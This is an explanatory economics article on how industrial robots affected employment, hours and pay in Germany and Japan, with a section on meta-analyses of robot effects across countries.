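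Workers in the high-robot industries spent 171 more days at their original plant, but about 91 fewer at other factories and 50 fewer in services. Their total time in work therefore rose by only 30 days, which is not statistically significant. Over the 20 years they earned about €3,400 less in total, or about 9 per cent of one year's pay, which is also within the margin of error.

Some occupations lost more than the average. Machine operators in high-robot industries lost about 41 per cent of a year's pay over the two decades, and workers in processing and maintenance lost about half as much. Managers, engineers and scientists may have gained slightly.

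Workers' earnings from the original plant rose by 43 per cent of a year's pay. They also spent an additional 171 days there, or 47 per cent of a year, which is enough to explain the whole gain. Dauth and colleagues link the gain to workers' moves into better jobs. The figures show that robots were associated with longer stays at the same employer, but not that the people who stayed earned more per day.

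### Why Japanese economists used robot prices

Like a growing firm, a booming industry may buy robots and hire workers at the same time, even if the robots did not cause the hiring. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) addressed this problem by studying what happened when robots became cheaper. If prices fell because engineers found better ways to build robots, growth in the industries that buy them did not cause the fall.

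The economists digitised surveys by the Japan Robot Association, which recorded the number and value of robots that Japanese makers shipped each year from 1978 to 2017. The surveys also listed each buyer's industry and what task the robots would do. The economists divided value by number to get an average price for each task. Welding robots became steadily cheaper, partly because makers replaced hydraulic drives with electric motors. The price of assembly robots fell less.

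This affected industries differently. Around 1980, makers of transport equipment, including cars, spent 46 per cent of their robot budgets on welding robots and 7 per cent on assembly robots. Electrical manufacturers spent 3 per cent on welding robots and 76 per cent on assembly robots. The price of robots for each industry is a weighted average:

ln(industry's robot price) = Σ (*s* × ln *p*)

Each industry's robot price is an average of the prices of robots for different tasks, weighted by each task's share of the industry's early robot spending. If welding robots become 40 per cent cheaper and other prices stay the same, the robot price falls by 21 per cent for makers of transport equipment but only 1.5 per cent for electrical manufacturers.

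Adachi and colleagues compared 13 industry groups over eight five-year periods, allowing for trade, offshoring, other technology and the make-up of the workforce. A 1 per cent fall in an industry's robot price increased its number of robots by 1.54 per cent and its employment by 0.44 per cent.

Electrical and transport manufacturers bought 68 per cent of the robots sold in Japan in 2017, so a surge in car sales could still have changed robot prices. The economists repeated the estimate with prices that left out each industry's own purchases, and then with export prices, and the employment gain stayed between 0.41 and 0.53 per cent. It rose to 0.83 per cent when they excluded both industries, so the result doesn't depend on the car industry.

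### Output, exports and the choice of years

In Japan, a 1 per cent fall in robot prices raised industrial output by 0.62 per cent, more than it raised employment, so output per worker and the number of jobs both rose. Outside electrical machinery, the industries' product prices fell by 0.26 per cent. The money value of output rose even as prices fell, which fits a price elasticity of demand above 1, as in Bessen's account of young industries.

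A price fall of 0.26 per cent is surprisingly large, because robots are a small part of the cost of most goods. Adachi and colleagues attribute this to robots becoming more capable as they became cheaper, so that firms could also use them for new tasks. Their estimate covers both changes, so it would probably be too high for a discount on an existing robot.

The extra sales came from within Japan. The economists found no rise in exports when robots became cheaper, even though Japanese makers of transport equipment sold about a third of their output abroad. A country with fewer exports might therefore see similar gains, provided its home market can absorb the extra goods.

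Industries that were already growing could also have distorted the result. Adachi and colleagues tested whether robot prices were related to employment 15 years earlier and found no link after allowing for other influences. But the test's standard error was 0.33, nearly as large as the main estimate, so it could have missed a substantial earlier trend.

The choice of years matters more. The table shows the rise in employment after a 1 per cent fall in robot prices, with standard errors in brackets.

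| Years in the analysis | Rise in employment (%) |
|---|---|
| 1978–2017 | 0.44 (0.08) |
| 1983–2017 | 0.41 (0.22) |
| 1988–2017 | 0.56 (0.31) |
| 1978–2012 | 0.22 (0.20) |
| 1978–2007 | 0.11 (0.26) |
| 1983–2012 | 0.00 (0.23) |

Without the years after 2012, the estimate falls by half or more and is no longer statistically different from zero. Adachi and colleagues conclude that a stable estimate needs a long run of data. But Japan's robot boom was in the 1980s, and robots per worker levelled off or fell after that. If cheaper robots created many jobs, one would expect to see the effect in the early decades too.

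When robot prices are adjusted for improvements in quality, a 1 per cent fall in price raises employment by only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent. The figure of 0.44 applies only to invoice prices. The smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that robots created fewer jobs in total, because prices fall much further when a better robot counts as a cheaper one.

### More jobs but shorter hours in Japanese regions

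Adachi and colleagues repeated the analysis for Japanese commuting zones, using robot prices to predict where robots would spread. Over 15-year periods, one more robot per thousand workers raised a zone's employment by 1.9 per cent and its manufacturing employment by 5.9 per cent. Employment outside manufacturing did not clearly change, so there is no sign in Japan of the growth in service jobs seen in Germany.

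A 1.9 per cent rise in employment would mean 19 more jobs for every robot, which is hard to believe. Migration is a likely reason for so large a figure, because the population of these zones rose by 1.8 per cent, almost as much as employment, and the share of people with a job did not clearly change. If workers moved in from other zones, some of the jobs gained in one zone were lost in another, so the regional figures can't be added up to a national total.

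One more robot per thousand workers also reduced the average worker's hours by 1.9 per cent and raised hourly pay by 4 per cent. Because employment also rose by 1.9 per cent, the total hours worked in a zone stayed about the same. Average pay per worker rose by about 2 per cent despite the shorter hours.

### Why the two countries differ

| | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1994–2014 | 1978–2017 |
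| Places or industries compared | 402 counties | 13 industry groups, and commuting zones |
| Source of outside variation | Robot adoption in seven other countries | Changes in robot prices |
| Manufacturing employment | Fell | Rose |
| Other employment | Rose, though imprecisely estimated | No clear change |
| Share of people employed | No clear change | No clear change |

The difference in method is one possible explanation, which economists have partly tested. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied the American regional method to Japan, using robot counts from the same international source as Dauth and colleagues. They found no clear link between robots and total employment, but a positive link with manufacturing employment. The use of robot prices is therefore probably not why factory jobs rose in Japan and fell in Germany.

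The choice of years affects the results in both countries, but nobody has shown that it explains the gap between them. When Dauth and colleagues used only data up to 2007, the estimated loss of manufacturing jobs for each additional robot per thousand workers fell from 0.47 to 0.13 per cent, which is well within the margin of error. So in Germany, too, the main result depends heavily on the later years. A fair test would compare the two countries over the same period with the same measure of robots.

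Trade is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The German estimates hardly changed when the economists allowed for trade with China and Eastern Europe, and in Japan the growth came from domestic sales. Dauth and colleagues plausibly suggest that exports helped German car regions, but they didn't test this directly.

Employment practices could matter in both countries. In German regions with above-average union membership, the number of people staying at their plants rose twice as much as elsewhere, and manufacturing job losses were about a third as large. This fits the evidence on works councils, but the difference in job losses is within the margin of error, and the regions may differ in other ways.

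The argument for Japan rests on history and interviews. Large Japanese manufacturers typically offered long-term employment, moved workers between jobs and negotiated with a company-wide union, so a welder whose task disappeared could expect another post. One early welding line, built with Kawasaki's Unimate robots, did the work of 20 welders over two shifts. Managers at three robot makers told Adachi and colleagues that these employment practices made workers more willing to accept robots. The economists present this as a reason Japan adopted robots early, but they did not test whether it also explains why employment rose.

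### The average across countries

Because these results vary so much, a meta-analysis, which combines estimates from many studies, is more informative than a study of any single country. *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) covers 644 estimates of the effect of robots on employment from 33 studies. The average effect was close to zero, but results were worse for workers in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations.

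The average could also be wrong if researchers or journals favour striking results. Guarascio and colleagues found signs of publication bias towards negative effects, especially for wages. Correcting for it left the average effect negligible. *Robots and wages* (2025), a separate meta-analysis of 2,468 estimates from 55 papers, also found an average wage effect near zero. It found little publication bias in general, but a preference for negative results in research on the United States. That is a reason not to treat the American results as typical, though it doesn't show that any particular American estimate is wrong.

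Robots can affect employment even when the average effect is near zero. Germany's losses in manufacturing and gains in services, for example, would average out to roughly zero. Conditions within each sector also matter, according to *Robots, ICT and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements. The paper compares sectors across 20 EU countries with different initial numbers of robots and different levels of investment in information technology.

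Robots may also have raised productivity less than many studies suggest. Schneider's *Do robots boost productivity?* (2025) combined more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and found a small boost at best, along with strong publication bias towards positive results. Small productivity gains leave little room for price cuts that would increase sales.
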